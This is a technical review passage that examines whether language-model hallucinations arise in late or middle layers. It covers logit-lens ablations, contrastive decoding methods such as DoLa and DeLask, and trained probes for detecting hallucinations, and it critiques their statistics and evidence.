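In the extraction errors that Yu and colleagues describe, the right answer is available at the subject's token but never becomes the model's prediction. The right answer might instead become the prediction at an intermediate layer and then be replaced by later layers. The hallucination would then arise in the upper layers, and stopping the model early would correct it. There is good evidence that this happens when the prompt contains false examples for the model to copy, but the evidence is much weaker for ordinary factual errors. DoLa, the best-known method that compares late layers with earlier ones, is based on nearly the opposite assumption, that the right answer becomes more probable in the upper layers.

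### Copying false examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, followed by a new item to classify. The labels were correct in one version and consistently wrong in the other, so that every positive sentence, for instance, was labelled "negative".

The team used the logit lens to read an answer from every layer of 11 models on 14 datasets. In the lower layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false examples. In higher layers, accuracy tended to keep rising with true examples but fell with false ones, a decline the team calls "overthinking". In GPT-J, accuracy with true and false examples diverged between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets.

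The logit lens decodes an intermediate layer's output without running the later layers, so it also acts as an ablation of those layers. The next table gives average accuracy in percent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points for each value.

| Model (layers kept) | False examples, full model | False examples, late layers removed | False examples, only late attention removed | False examples, only late MLPs removed | True examples, full model | True examples, late layers removed |
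|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (30 of 48) | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J (16 of 28) | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX (32 of 44) | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Without its late layers, GPT-J regains 10.3 of the 28.1 points it loses with false examples, and its score on true examples drops only a little. GPT-2 XL gains under 3 points and GPT-NeoX under 1, and differences that small could be due to chance. Llama-2-7B, which is not in the table, did better on all 14 datasets when the team stopped it after layer 19.

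In GPT-J, removing only the late attention has almost the same effect as removing the late layers. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. They picked the five heads that best matched this pattern on a toy task and set their outputs to zero. Across the 14 datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples, while removing five random heads barely helped. On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, compared with a difference of about zero for random heads.

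In this setting, a better answer can be read from the middle of the model, but specific late attention heads override it with a false answer copied from the prompt. The team argues that such prompts resemble real ones, since an inexperienced programmer might use the wrong method name throughout a file and the model would continue the pattern. But these heads can't explain why a model gets a birthplace wrong in reply to a plain question, because that prompt contains no false examples to copy.

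### DoLa and facts that emerge late

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposed a decoding method, or way of choosing the next word, that requires no retraining. Its example is the capital of Washington state. "Seattle" is a plausible city name at every depth, so its probability stays about the same. The probability of "Olympia", the right answer, grows as the upper layers add factual knowledge, but it may not grow enough to overtake that of "Seattle". DoLa therefore scores words by how much their probability grows from earlier to later layers.

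Let q_N(x) be the final probability of word x, and q_M(x) its probability when the logit lens reads an earlier layer M. The score is

F(x) = log [ q_N(x) / q_M(x) ] if q_N(x) ≥ α · max q_N, otherwise −∞

and a softmax turns the scores into new probabilities. Suppose the right word rises from 0.10 to 0.35 and a wrong one from 0.30 to 0.40. Ordinary decoding picks the wrong word. The log ratios are 1.25 for the right word and 0.29 for the wrong one, so DoLa picks the right one.

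The condition on q_N(x) is a plausibility cut-off, with α set to 0.1. Without it, a nonsensical word whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.002 would score 3.0 and beat both. Here the cut-off is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, which excludes that word.

DoLa chooses layer M afresh for each token, taking the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

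JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

which is zero when they are identical. When LLaMA-7B named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, this divergence stayed high into the top layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", while for words such as "was" and "the" it was already small from the middle layers on. The search for M covers only part of the stack, such as the upper or lower half, which the team selected on validation data.

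If late layers had replaced a right answer with a wrong one, DoLa would make the error worse. Suppose the right word's probability fell from 0.40 in an earlier layer to 0.35 in the final layer, while the wrong word's rose from 0.20 to 0.40. The log ratios of final to earlier probability would be −0.13 for the right word and 0.69 for the wrong one, so DoLa would favour the wrong word more strongly than ordinary decoding does. When DoLa succeeds, it is therefore evidence that the late layers were helping.

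Chuang and colleagues report that DoLa raised the original LLaMA models' scores on TruthfulQA for answers that are both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 points. Some of this gain came from fewer refusals. TruthfulQA counts the reply "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative. With DoLa, the 33-billion-parameter model gave that reply to 8.2% of questions instead of 38.1%, and its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

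When M was chosen at random, DoLa did worse than ordinary decoding, so the choice of layer matters. But the best range of layers to choose M from varied with the task. In validation, the upper layers worked best for TruthfulQA and the lower ones for maths problems and for FACTOR, a test in which the model has to pick the right continuation of a passage. The team attributes this to long continuations containing many words that state no fact. When M was fixed, layer 10 was best on one random sample of maths problems and layer 2 on another, which makes it hard to infer from DoLa's settings where factual knowledge is located.

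Later tests of DoLa are less favourable. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried it on ten models and found a flaw in the original scoring. Chuang and colleagues had summed the raw scores F over the words of an answer without first applying the softmax. These scores are log ratios, which can be positive, so an answer could gain just by being longer. Log-probabilities are never positive, so extra words cannot raise an answer's total. With the softmax, DoLa's gain for LLaMA-7B on one TruthfulQA measure shrank from 23 points to 11.

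Other papers have used DoLa as a baseline for their own decoding methods, including one by Yu and colleagues, *Listen to the Layers* by Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), and *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026). The next table shows results on MC1, the percentage of TruthfulQA questions for which the model gives the one correct option a higher probability than every false one.

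| Model | Tested by | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Chuang and colleagues | 25.6 | 32.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | Chuang and colleagues | 30.8 | 31.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Da Silva and colleagues | 23 | 26 |
| Gemma-7B | *Attention-Guided Layer Selection* | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Da Silva and colleagues | 32 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Subbalakshmi and colleagues | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | Da Silva and colleagues | 44 | 39 |
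| Qwen2.5-7B | Subbalakshmi and colleagues | 38.3 | 21.3 |

DoLa gave Llama-3-8B no gain even with the best of all the settings Da Silva and colleagues tried. They also tracked the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers. Both stay low and then begin to rise at the same layer, so an early layer contains little information that could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Some later methods keep the contrast but change what the model's output is compared with. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a single early layer can't suit every candidate word, and instead tracks how each word's probability grows across layers. *PruneCD* (2025) compares the full model with a copy that lacks some of its layers.

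### When a wrong reading takes over

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) describe something closer to a model losing a right answer. They used prompts in which one cue settles the meaning of an ambiguous word. In one example, the word "river" shows that "bank" means a riverbank, but the small model Qwen3-0.6B answers as if it meant a financial institution. At layer 15, the logit lens output at the answer position still includes "river" and "water". By layers 23 and 27, "money" and "finance" dominate.

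To follow this shift, the team sorts the top words at each layer into those that fit the intended meaning and those that fit the competing one. The contextual alignment score is the intended group's share of the total alignment:

CAS(ℓ) = Σ_intended |cos(h(ℓ), u_v)| / Σ_all |cos(h(ℓ), u_v)|

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state and u_v is the row of the unembedding matrix for word v. Three layers serve as markers. Onset is where the score starts a sustained decline, inversion is where it first falls below 0.8, and commitment is where it becomes low and stays low up to the output.

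The markers are less exact than their names suggest. At a score of 0.79, just past the "inversion" marker, the intended meaning still has almost four times the alignment of its competitor. The formula also takes absolute values, so a word that the hidden state points away from counts as much as one it points towards.

The team's main statistical result is a correlation of −0.863 between the final layer's score and the hallucination rate. This correlation would be strong wherever the error began, because the final hidden state produces the output, and a wrong answer is almost guaranteed if that state aligns with words for the wrong meaning. A similar correlation at the onset layer would be better evidence that the marker finds the start of an error, but the paper reports only the final layer's.

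Bhatia and colleagues studied four models with 135 million to about 1 billion parameters. They replaced tokens in the prompt and measured how the output changed to see which cues the models rely on, but they did not alter the layers between onset and commitment. The tracing therefore shows when the wrong reading becomes visible through the logit lens in small models, but not which layers cause it.

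### Damping layers that reverse the prediction

Li, You and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that late layers cause factual errors, in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*. When they removed layers in the upper half of LLaMA3-8B, accuracy on TruthfulQA sometimes rose. They concluded that deep layers are a primary source of hallucinations and built a method, DeLask, to weaken the layers at fault.

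DeLask reads a next-word distribution p(j) from each layer j with the logit lens and computes how the layer changed it, Δ(j) = p(j) − p(j−1). It then compares the direction of this change with that of the change before:

c(j) = cos( Δ(j), Δ(j−1) )

A negative value means that layer j partly undoes what the previous layer did. When c(j) falls below −0.15, DeLask blends the layer's hidden state with the one below it:

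h(j) ← a · h(j) + (1 − a) · h(j−1), with a = σ(β · c(j))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The rule covers layers from the middle of the stack up to two below the top. The team exempts the last layer, although its value of c is negative too, because skipping it spoils the output.

At the published setting of β = 0.01, DeLask roughly halves whatever a flagged layer adds to the residual stream. The weight a depends on how sharp the reversal is, but at this setting it always lies between 0.497 and 0.500.

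A reversal is an unreliable sign of error. Suppose one layer moves 0.10 of probability from "Olympia" to "Seattle" and the next layer moves it back. Then c is −1, and DeLask halves the contribution of the layer that corrected the mistake. If the first layer instead moves probability to "Olympia" and the second introduces the mistake by moving it back to "Seattle", c is still −1, because the measure doesn't depend on which word is right. Gupta and colleagues found that the top-ranked words in early layers are usually replaced later, which also suggests that reversals are a normal part of reaching an answer.

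The gains are small. On LLaMA3-8B, DeLask improved nine scores by 0.2 to 2.0 points. The largest gain, from 39.72% to 41.74% on MC1, corresponds to about 16 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, and TruthfulQA is also the test on which the paper compares values for the threshold and β. (In that comparison, the paper prints the MC1 baseline as 27.72%, presumably a misprint.)

The same comparison gives a rough idea of how noisy the scores are. Reducing β from 0.01 to 0.001 changes the weight a by less than 0.003, which should make almost no difference to MC2, a measure of how much probability the model gives to true answers as a group. Yet the MC2 score drops from 58.76 to 56.62, below the 57.10 of ordinary decoding. This drop of 2.1 points is larger than the 1.7 points that DeLask gained over ordinary decoding.

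Another of the team's tests weakens the argument that the deepest layers cause the errors. DeLask scored 72.65% on TriviaQA's quiz questions when it was active from layer 16 upwards. When it was active only from layer 20 upwards, it scored 71.52%, slightly below the 71.61% of ordinary decoding, and it also did slightly worse than ordinary decoding on two of the other four datasets. Much of the benefit therefore depends on layers 16 to 19, just above the middle of the model. The paper has no control that halves the same number of randomly chosen layers, so the gains could also come from damping the upper half in general.

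### Disagreement in the middle layers

Subbalakshmi and colleagues look for trouble lower down. Their decoder, CoCoA, generates several candidate phrases at points where more than one next word is plausible. For each phrase S, it averages the hidden states over the phrase's tokens and measures how much this average changes direction from one layer to the next. The disagreement score D(S) is the average change over the middle third of the stack, which is layers 10 to 21 in Llama-3.1-8B. The main version of CoCoA then picks the phrase with the highest value of

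log p(S) · [1 + α · D(S)]

Because log p(S) is negative, disagreement lowers a phrase's value, and lowers it more when the phrase is improbable. Setting α to zero keeps the search over phrases but ignores the layers. The results on TruthfulQA for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, separate the two effects:

| Decoding | Truthful | Truthful × informative | "No comment" replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.0 | 37.8 | 13.5 |
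| Search over phrases, α = 0 | 76.3 | 42.2 | 23.3 |
| With disagreement penalty, α = 1 | 80.0 | 50.2 | 22.1 |

Most of the gain in truthfulness doesn't depend on information from the layers, and part of it comes from the model refusing to answer more often. But the penalty contributes about two thirds of the gain in the combined score, so the middle layers seem to carry a useful signal in this model. The same kind of penalty didn't help Qwen2.5-14B, whose combined score fell from 42.7% to 40.2%, or the 32-billion-parameter version, whose score stayed about the same.

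The team has little evidence for choosing the middle third in particular. Using all layers gave a combined score of 42.8%, barely more than using none, while using layers 10 to 21 gave 48.1%. But the all-layer figures are identical to those in another table for a variant of D that compares each layer with the last one, so the comparison may mix two measures. The paper also doesn't test late layers alone. And since CoCoA chooses between finished phrases without changing any layer, its success wouldn't show that the middle layers produce the errors.

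### Switching off attention one layer at a time

Li, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate*, concluded that the first and last layers are most prone to convey hallucinations and that the middle ones may contain factual knowledge. They set the attention output of one layer at a time to zero in four open models and had GPT-3.5 judge the answers. Switching off layer 3 of Llama-2-7B-Chat raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 2 points, and switching off layer 13 of the 18-layer Gemma-2B raised it by about 4 points on HaluEval, another set of questions. Switching off middle layers often severely hurt performance.

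They tried only 8 to 10 layers per model, but that is enough for the best one to look good by luck. Suppose switching off a layer changes whether the answer is right on a fifth of the questions, but is as likely to correct an answer as to spoil it, so it has no real effect on accuracy. The measured difference would then have a standard deviation of √(0.2/817), or 1.6 percentage points, on TruthfulQA's 817 questions, and 2.0 points on the 500 questions sampled from HaluEval. On average, the best of eight such layers would appear to raise accuracy by about 2.2 points on TruthfulQA, and the best of nine by about 3.0 points on HaluEval.

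Llama-2's gain is therefore about what chance would give. Chance alone would produce a gain as large as Gemma's in nearly one in five such searches. If only a tenth of the answers changed, that would fall to about 2%, but the team ran eight searches (four models on two benchmarks) and the paper highlights the largest gain. It reports neither how many answers changed nor a significance test. The team averaged over several runs, which evens out random variation in the wording of answers but not chance differences in which questions are in the test.

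The damage from switching off middle layers is more convincing, and it fits Geva and colleagues' finding that attention extracts the answer in the middle and upper layers, but it doesn't show that the outer layers convey hallucinations. Mistral-7B, for example, did not improve on TruthfulQA with any layer switched off. Li, Chi and colleagues still count this model in favour of their conclusion, because switching off its first or last layers did little harm. Those layers may instead contribute little to the model's answers on this test, whether right or wrong.

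### Whether facts and errors can both emerge late

DoLa assumes that facts emerge in late layers, and DeLask assumes that errors do. Both can be true of the same model, but not of the same error. Let D_M be the logarithm of the right word's probability divided by the wrong word's at an earlier layer M, and let G be the change in this quantity from there to the output:

D_N = D_M + G

The model makes the error if D_N is negative. DoLa can correct it only if G is positive, which means the late layers favoured the right word. Stopping at layer M corrects it only if D_M is positive, which means the right word was ahead at that point. The two methods can't both correct the same error, because if G and D_M were both positive, D_N would be positive too. In the example with 0.10 and 0.35, D_M is −1.10 and G is +0.97, so stopping early would make the wrong word win by more. Weakening the late layers,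 as DeLask does, has the same limitation as stopping early, as long as the layers' contributions add up.

Neither method corrects a third group of errors, in which the right word is behind at layer M and falls further behind afterwards. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) suggests that these errors are common for rarely mentioned facts. It tested 24 settings of a DoLa-like contrast on 400 answers that models gave with high confidence, half of them wrong and half right. Among the settings that kept at least 97% of the right answers, the best corrected only 2 to 4 more answers than it made wrong. The paper attributes this to the middle layers not favouring the right answer for such facts, in which case the late layers have no right answer to replace.

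Removing a late layer can correct an answer even if that layer did not malfunction, as the four-layer example in the first section illustrates. Real models tend to settle on answers late, whether right or wrong. In Agarwal's measurements, the subject determines the prediction only well past the middle of the stack, and Da Silva and colleagues found that right and wrong answers begin to rise at the same layer. Removing late layers can therefore eliminate some wrong answers simply because right and wrong answers both form there. Halawi and colleagues could separate the two explanations because they ran the same task with true and false examples, and removing the late layers of GPT-J helped only with the false ones. DeLask's evaluation does not compare successful and failing runs in this way.

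## Trained probes and the view that middle layers carry the clearest signal

Unlike the logit lens, a trained probe can use any pattern in a hidden state that tends to accompany wrong answers, even one that has no effect on the next word. In several model families, researchers who train a separate probe on every layer usually get their best results between about 40% and 80% of the way through the model, and many conclude that the middle layers carry the clearest sign of a hallucination. But accuracy changes little around the best layer, and which layer is best depends on the model and perhaps on who wrote the answers. A probe's success at a layer also doesn't show that the error began there.

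### How a probe study works

A probe study needs answers labelled correct or wrong. In a free-generation test, the model under study writes the answers, and a person, a matching rule or another model labels them. In a supplied-answer test, the model only reads right and wrong answers that come with the dataset. Researchers usually drop refusals from free-generation tests, because a refusal is easy to spot and isn't a hallucination.

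The researcher then runs the model on each question and answer and saves the hidden states. A 20-token answer in a 32-layer model yields 640 vectors, but a simple probe takes only one, so the researcher has to choose a token. Common choices are the last token of the question, the last token of the answer, and the token that gives the specific fact asked for.

For each layer, the researcher trains a classifier on the chosen token's vectors. The simplest kind is logistic regression, which gives an example with hidden state h the hallucination probability

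p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the logistic function, w contains one weight for each entry of h, and b is an offset. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

J(w, b) = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + (λ/2) |w|²

over N examples, with y = 1 for a hallucinated answer and y = 0 for a correct one. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred training examples could fit the labels perfectly by exploiting accidents of the sample.

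Finally, the researcher scores each probe on examples held back from training and plots AUROC against layer number. The best of 32 test scores is partly luck, so careful studies choose the layer on separate validation data. (Some researchers choose it without labels, for example by the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary.)

### SAPLMA and its five layers

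*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, an early and much-copied probe. Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, companies and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value that belongs to something else, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The probe was a small neural network classifier with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning facts about the test topic.

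The team tested five layers of two 32-layer models, Meta's OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7B. They also had OPT generate statements by continuing from a true sentence. Three people checked the resulting 245 statements, and the team then used a classifier trained on the supplied statements to judge the generated ones.

| Layer | OPT, supplied statements (accuracy) | Llama-2, supplied statements (accuracy) | OPT, its own statements (AUROC) |
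|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 83.0% | 0.661 |
| 20 | 71.0% | 80.6% | 0.718 |
| 24 | 68.9% | 76.2% | 0.744 |
| 28 | 65.1% | 73.2% | 0.761 |
| 32 | 64.5% | 71.1% | 0.759 |

SAPLMA therefore has no single best layer. On supplied statements, layer 20 worked best for OPT and layer 16 for Llama-2, while layer 28 worked best on statements OPT generated itself. Since layer 16 was the lowest tested, the peak for Llama-2 may be lower still. Later papers describe the method differently. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) correctly lists the five layers and the three-layer classifier, whereas *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) calls the classifier a logistic regression in one passage and a two-layer network in another.

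Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for the move from layer 20 to layer 28. They report that layer 28's lead in accuracy is statistically significant, but their test apparently compares 14 training runs of each classifier, which doesn't account for the small number of statements. With 245 statements, an AUROC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.03. The difference between layers 28 and 32 is far too small to be meaningful, though the rise from layer 16 is probably real. The study's only evidence on a model's own statements therefore suggests that the signal is clearest near the top of the network.

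### Which token to probe

SAPLMA reads the last token of a statement. That works for short sentences, but a chat model may give its answer early and then keep writing. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, use the example "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". They call "Hartford" the exact answer, meaning the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct, whatever follows. They use another language model to find these tokens in each response.

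The team ran free-generation tests on ten datasets with four models from the Mistral and Llama-3 families and trained linear probes on every layer. The next table compares tokens for the two chat models, using the layer that performed best on validation data for each token. Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to.

| Probed token | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, maths | Llama-3, TriviaQA | Llama-3, Winobias | Llama-3, maths |
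|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The exact answer gives the best result in every column. The signal is strong right after the question, weakens as the model writes, peaks at the exact answer and recovers a little towards the end. Middle to later layers were often the best. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) uses the exact answer token for its analysis and checks its conclusions with other tokens.

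Orgad and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another. Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, but none could fall below it, because the team counted a score of 0.4, for example, as 0.6 to allow for signals that reverse between datasets. A more informative baseline is a detector that uses only the probabilities the model gave to the exact answer's tokens. The transferred probes rarely beat it, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. A good layer for detecting factual errors may therefore contain little that helps detect arithmetic errors.

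In another experiment, the team sampled 30 answers to each of TriviaQA's quiz questions and trained probes to recognise the pattern the answers formed. The probes easily recognised questions that drew many different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but did much worse on questions where the model kept repeating the same wrong answer, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67. The hidden states seem to reflect how much the model's answers vary more clearly than whether a consistent answer is wrong.

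Orgad and colleagues then used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. This raised accuracy, by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including groups where the model usually gave a wrong answer. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one. But the probe scores each answer after the model has written it. Recognising a name as correct can be easier than recalling it, so the right answer may not have been readable from the model's internal state before it began to respond.

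### Peaks found in 2026

Three studies from 2026 compare layers in more recent models. One of them, *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, January 2026), tested detection on freely generated answers. Each model answered every question once, and GPT-4o labelled the answer by comparing it with a reference. Its detector is a small transformer with millions of parameters that takes in the hidden states of many tokens from one layer. For the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, the detector's AUROC rose unevenly through the layers, peaked at 0.877 around layer 20, and then declined.

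That peak matches the team's main result for this model and dataset when the detector uses both question and answer tokens, so the layer comparison presumably used both. With question tokens alone, the detector reached 0.840, so it can predict many errors before the model begins its answer. Bhatnagar and colleagues expect it to work when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, but not when the training text was wrong or the model's reasoning was faulty.

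*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, June 2026) reports supplied-answer tests on three chat models. The models were quantised, meaning that their weights were stored at reduced precision, here 4 bits each, so that they fit on an ordinary graphics card. Aiersilan used 400 items from each of four datasets and trained two probes per layer, a linear probe and a neural network with two hidden layers. The best linear probes scored 0.904 to 0.915 on TruthfulQA, 0.921 to 0.960 on the fact-checking set FEVER, and at least 0.997 on HaluEval and on a synthetic set.

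The neural network never beat the linear probe by more than 0.010. This is weak evidence that the signal is linear, because each probe had only about 280 training items, too few for a flexible classifier to learn a complicated pattern reliably. Lee and colleagues made the same comparison with thousands of training examples and found differences of at most 0.002, which is better evidence.

The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The synthetic set has 400 items built from only 78 facts, so the same facts appear in both the training and test items. On HaluEval, even a simple statistic of the first layer's attention reached 0.941 for Llama, so the benchmark's false answers may differ from the true ones in ways that are easy to detect with little processing.

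The August study by Lee and colleagues also used supplied answers, with three larger datasets: TruthfulQA, FaithDial and the dialogue part of HaluEval. The next table shows the best layer for each model in the three studies. The results are on WebQuestions for Bhatnagar and colleagues and on TruthfulQA for the other two (linear probes).

| Study | Model | Answers written by | Best layer | Relative depth |
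|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | the model | about 14 of 32 | 0.44 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | the model | about 20 of 28 | 0.71 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | the model | about 28 of 35 | 0.80 |
| Aiersilan | Llama-3.1-8B | the dataset | 13 of 32 | 0.41 |
| Aiersilan | Mistral-7B | the dataset | 16 of 32 | 0.50 |
| Aiersilan | Qwen2.5-7B | the dataset | 19 of 28 | 0.68 |
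| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | the dataset | 14 of 32 | 0.44 |
| Lee and colleagues | Mistral-7B | the dataset | 16 of 32 | 0.50 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | the dataset | 18 of 28 | 0.64 |

For the same model, the studies agree to within two layers on where the signal is clearest, although they used different model versions and classifiers. Across models, the relative depth of that layer ranges from 0.41 to 0.80, so "middle layers" is a loose description.

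Probes that agree on the layer may still detect different things. In a supplied-answer test, the same question usually appears once with a true answer and once with a false one. A detector that is given only the question must score both the same, so it can do no better than chance. But a question-only detector scored 0.840 on WebQuestions in Bhatnagar and colleagues' free-generation test. Such a detector can succeed there by identifying questions that the model is likely to get wrong, whereas a supplied-answer probe has to distinguish between two answers to the same question.

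Lee and colleagues ran a small pilot comparing supplied answers with the model's own, using the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and 817 TruthfulQA questions. A classifier trained and tested on supplied answers scored 0.943. They then scored the model's own answers using the direction in which supplied false answers differ on average from true ones, and the AUROC was 0.477, about chance. The corresponding direction for the model's own answers was almost at right angles to the first, with a cosine of −0.095. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did transfer to OPT's own statements to some extent, so the failure may not be universal, but a high score on supplied answers can't be assumed to carry over to answers the model writes.

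Lee and colleagues found a similar separation between datasets. The directions for TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FaithDial have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.12 with one another, compared with 0.85 for two halves of TruthfulQA that cover different question categories. Middle layers work well for all three datasets largely because they contain a different useful direction for each.

### How sharp the peak is

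Some layer always scores highest, even when scores barely differ between layers. Aiersilan's two probes for Qwen on HaluEval used the same hidden states, but the linear probe peaked at layer 19 with an AUROC of 0.997, and the neural network peaked at layer 25 with 0.998. For Llama on HaluEval, the AUROC stays near 0.998 from about layer 12 to layer 24. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02. A difference that small is hard to measure here because each test set has only about 80 items, and an AUROC of 0.91 on 80 items has a standard error of roughly 0.03.

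Lee and colleagues measured how much choosing the wrong layer lowers performance, using far more data: 4,135 to 20,000 examples per dataset. The table gives AUROC averaged over their three models. "Best single layer" means the layer that turned out best for each model and dataset.

| Layers used | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way up | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.910 |
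| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Best single layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Five chosen layers, averaged | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |

On average, the best layer outperforms the fixed middle layer by 0.011, or about 11 more correctly ranked pairs per thousand. TruthfulQA has the sharpest peak, and even there the middle layer trails the best layer by only 0.016. Layer 16 is both the middle layer and the best one for Mistral on TruthfulQA, so the gap comes from Llama and Qwen, where it averages about 0.024.

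The strength of the penalty on large weights mattered more than the exact layer. On chat versions of the models, making the penalty a thousand times stronger raised the best single layer's average score from 0.935 to 0.957, twice the gain from moving off the middle layer. The choice of token can matter even more. In Orgad and colleagues' results for Mistral on TriviaQA, probing the exact answer instead of the last token of the response raised the score by 0.14.

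The row with five chosen layers is LayerMix, a method that Lee and colleagues propose so that nobody has to know the best layer in advance. It has three steps:

1. For every layer, split the training data into five parts, train a penalised logistic regression on four of them and test it on the fifth. Repeat until each part has served as the test, and average the five AUROCs to get the layer's score.
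2. Keep the K layers with the highest scores, with K = 5 by default.
3. Train a new logistic regression on all the training data for each of these layers, and average their predicted probabilities.

For an input x, with f(ℓ) the classifier for layer ℓ and h(ℓ) the hidden state there, the final prediction is

p(x) = (1/K) Σ f(ℓ)( h(ℓ)(x) )

where the sum runs over the chosen layers. They usually form a block. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, LayerMix chose layers 17 to 21. Scoring the layers and training the classifiers takes about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples.

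LayerMix beats the best single layer by only 0.002, and Lee and colleagues present it mainly as a way to avoid a separate search for the best layer. The small gain needn't mean that the five layers contain different information, because averaging several classifiers also reduces the random errors that each picks up from its training data. Results for K = 3, 5, 7 and 10 all lie between 0.952 and 0.954, which again fits a broad plateau.

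The signal weakens modestly towards the output. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard signals of confidence because predicting the next word doesn't require them. But a probe on the last layer still scores 0.918 in Lee and colleagues' results, so most of the signal a probe can use remains there. Azaria and Mitchell found almost no decline between layer 28 and the last layer for statements that OPT generated.

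### Removing the mean difference

Lee and colleagues also conclude that a single direction dominates the signal and is necessary for detection. This direction, which they call the mean shift, is the average hidden state of the hallucinated examples at a given layer minus that of the correct ones. When they removed the component along this direction from every hidden state and trained a logistic regression on the rest, the average AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.499.

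The fall to chance follows from the arithmetic of logistic regression, whatever the hidden states contain. Removing the component along δ makes the two class averages in the training data identical, because the only difference between them was δ itself. Now consider a classifier with all its weights at zero. It gives every example the same probability, and the offset b that fits best makes this probability equal to π, the share of hallucinated examples. At that point the slope of the loss J with respect to the weights is

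(1/N) Σ (π − y) h = −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

and the penalty adds nothing, since its slope at zero weights is zero. When the averages coincide, the whole slope is therefore zero. J is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys in which training could end up, so a point with zero slope is a global minimum. The best logistic regression ignores the hidden state altogether. With equal scores for all examples, the AUROC is 0.5.

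A signal that perfectly separates hallucinated answers from correct ones could remain after the removal without a linear probe detecting it. For example, some entry of the hidden state might always be 0 for hallucinated answers, and −1 or +1 equally often for correct ones. Both averages are 0, so a logistic regression gives the entry no weight, but a rule that checks whether the entry is far from zero separates the classes without error. The same procedure would reduce any linear probe to chance, including one trained to detect whether an answer contains the letter "e".

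Lee and colleagues estimated δ only from the training part of each split to guard against artefacts. This prevents leakage from the test data, but it also makes the training averages exactly equal, which guarantees the collapse. Rescaling each entry of the hidden states before or after the removal doesn't change this, since the averages remain equal. A non-linear classifier trained on what is left after the removal would be a real test of whether any signal remains.

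They also scored each example only by its position along the mean shift δ. This score alone is a strong detector, with an average AUROC of 0.834, but it falls well short of the 0.952 from a linear probe (penalised logistic regression on the full hidden state).

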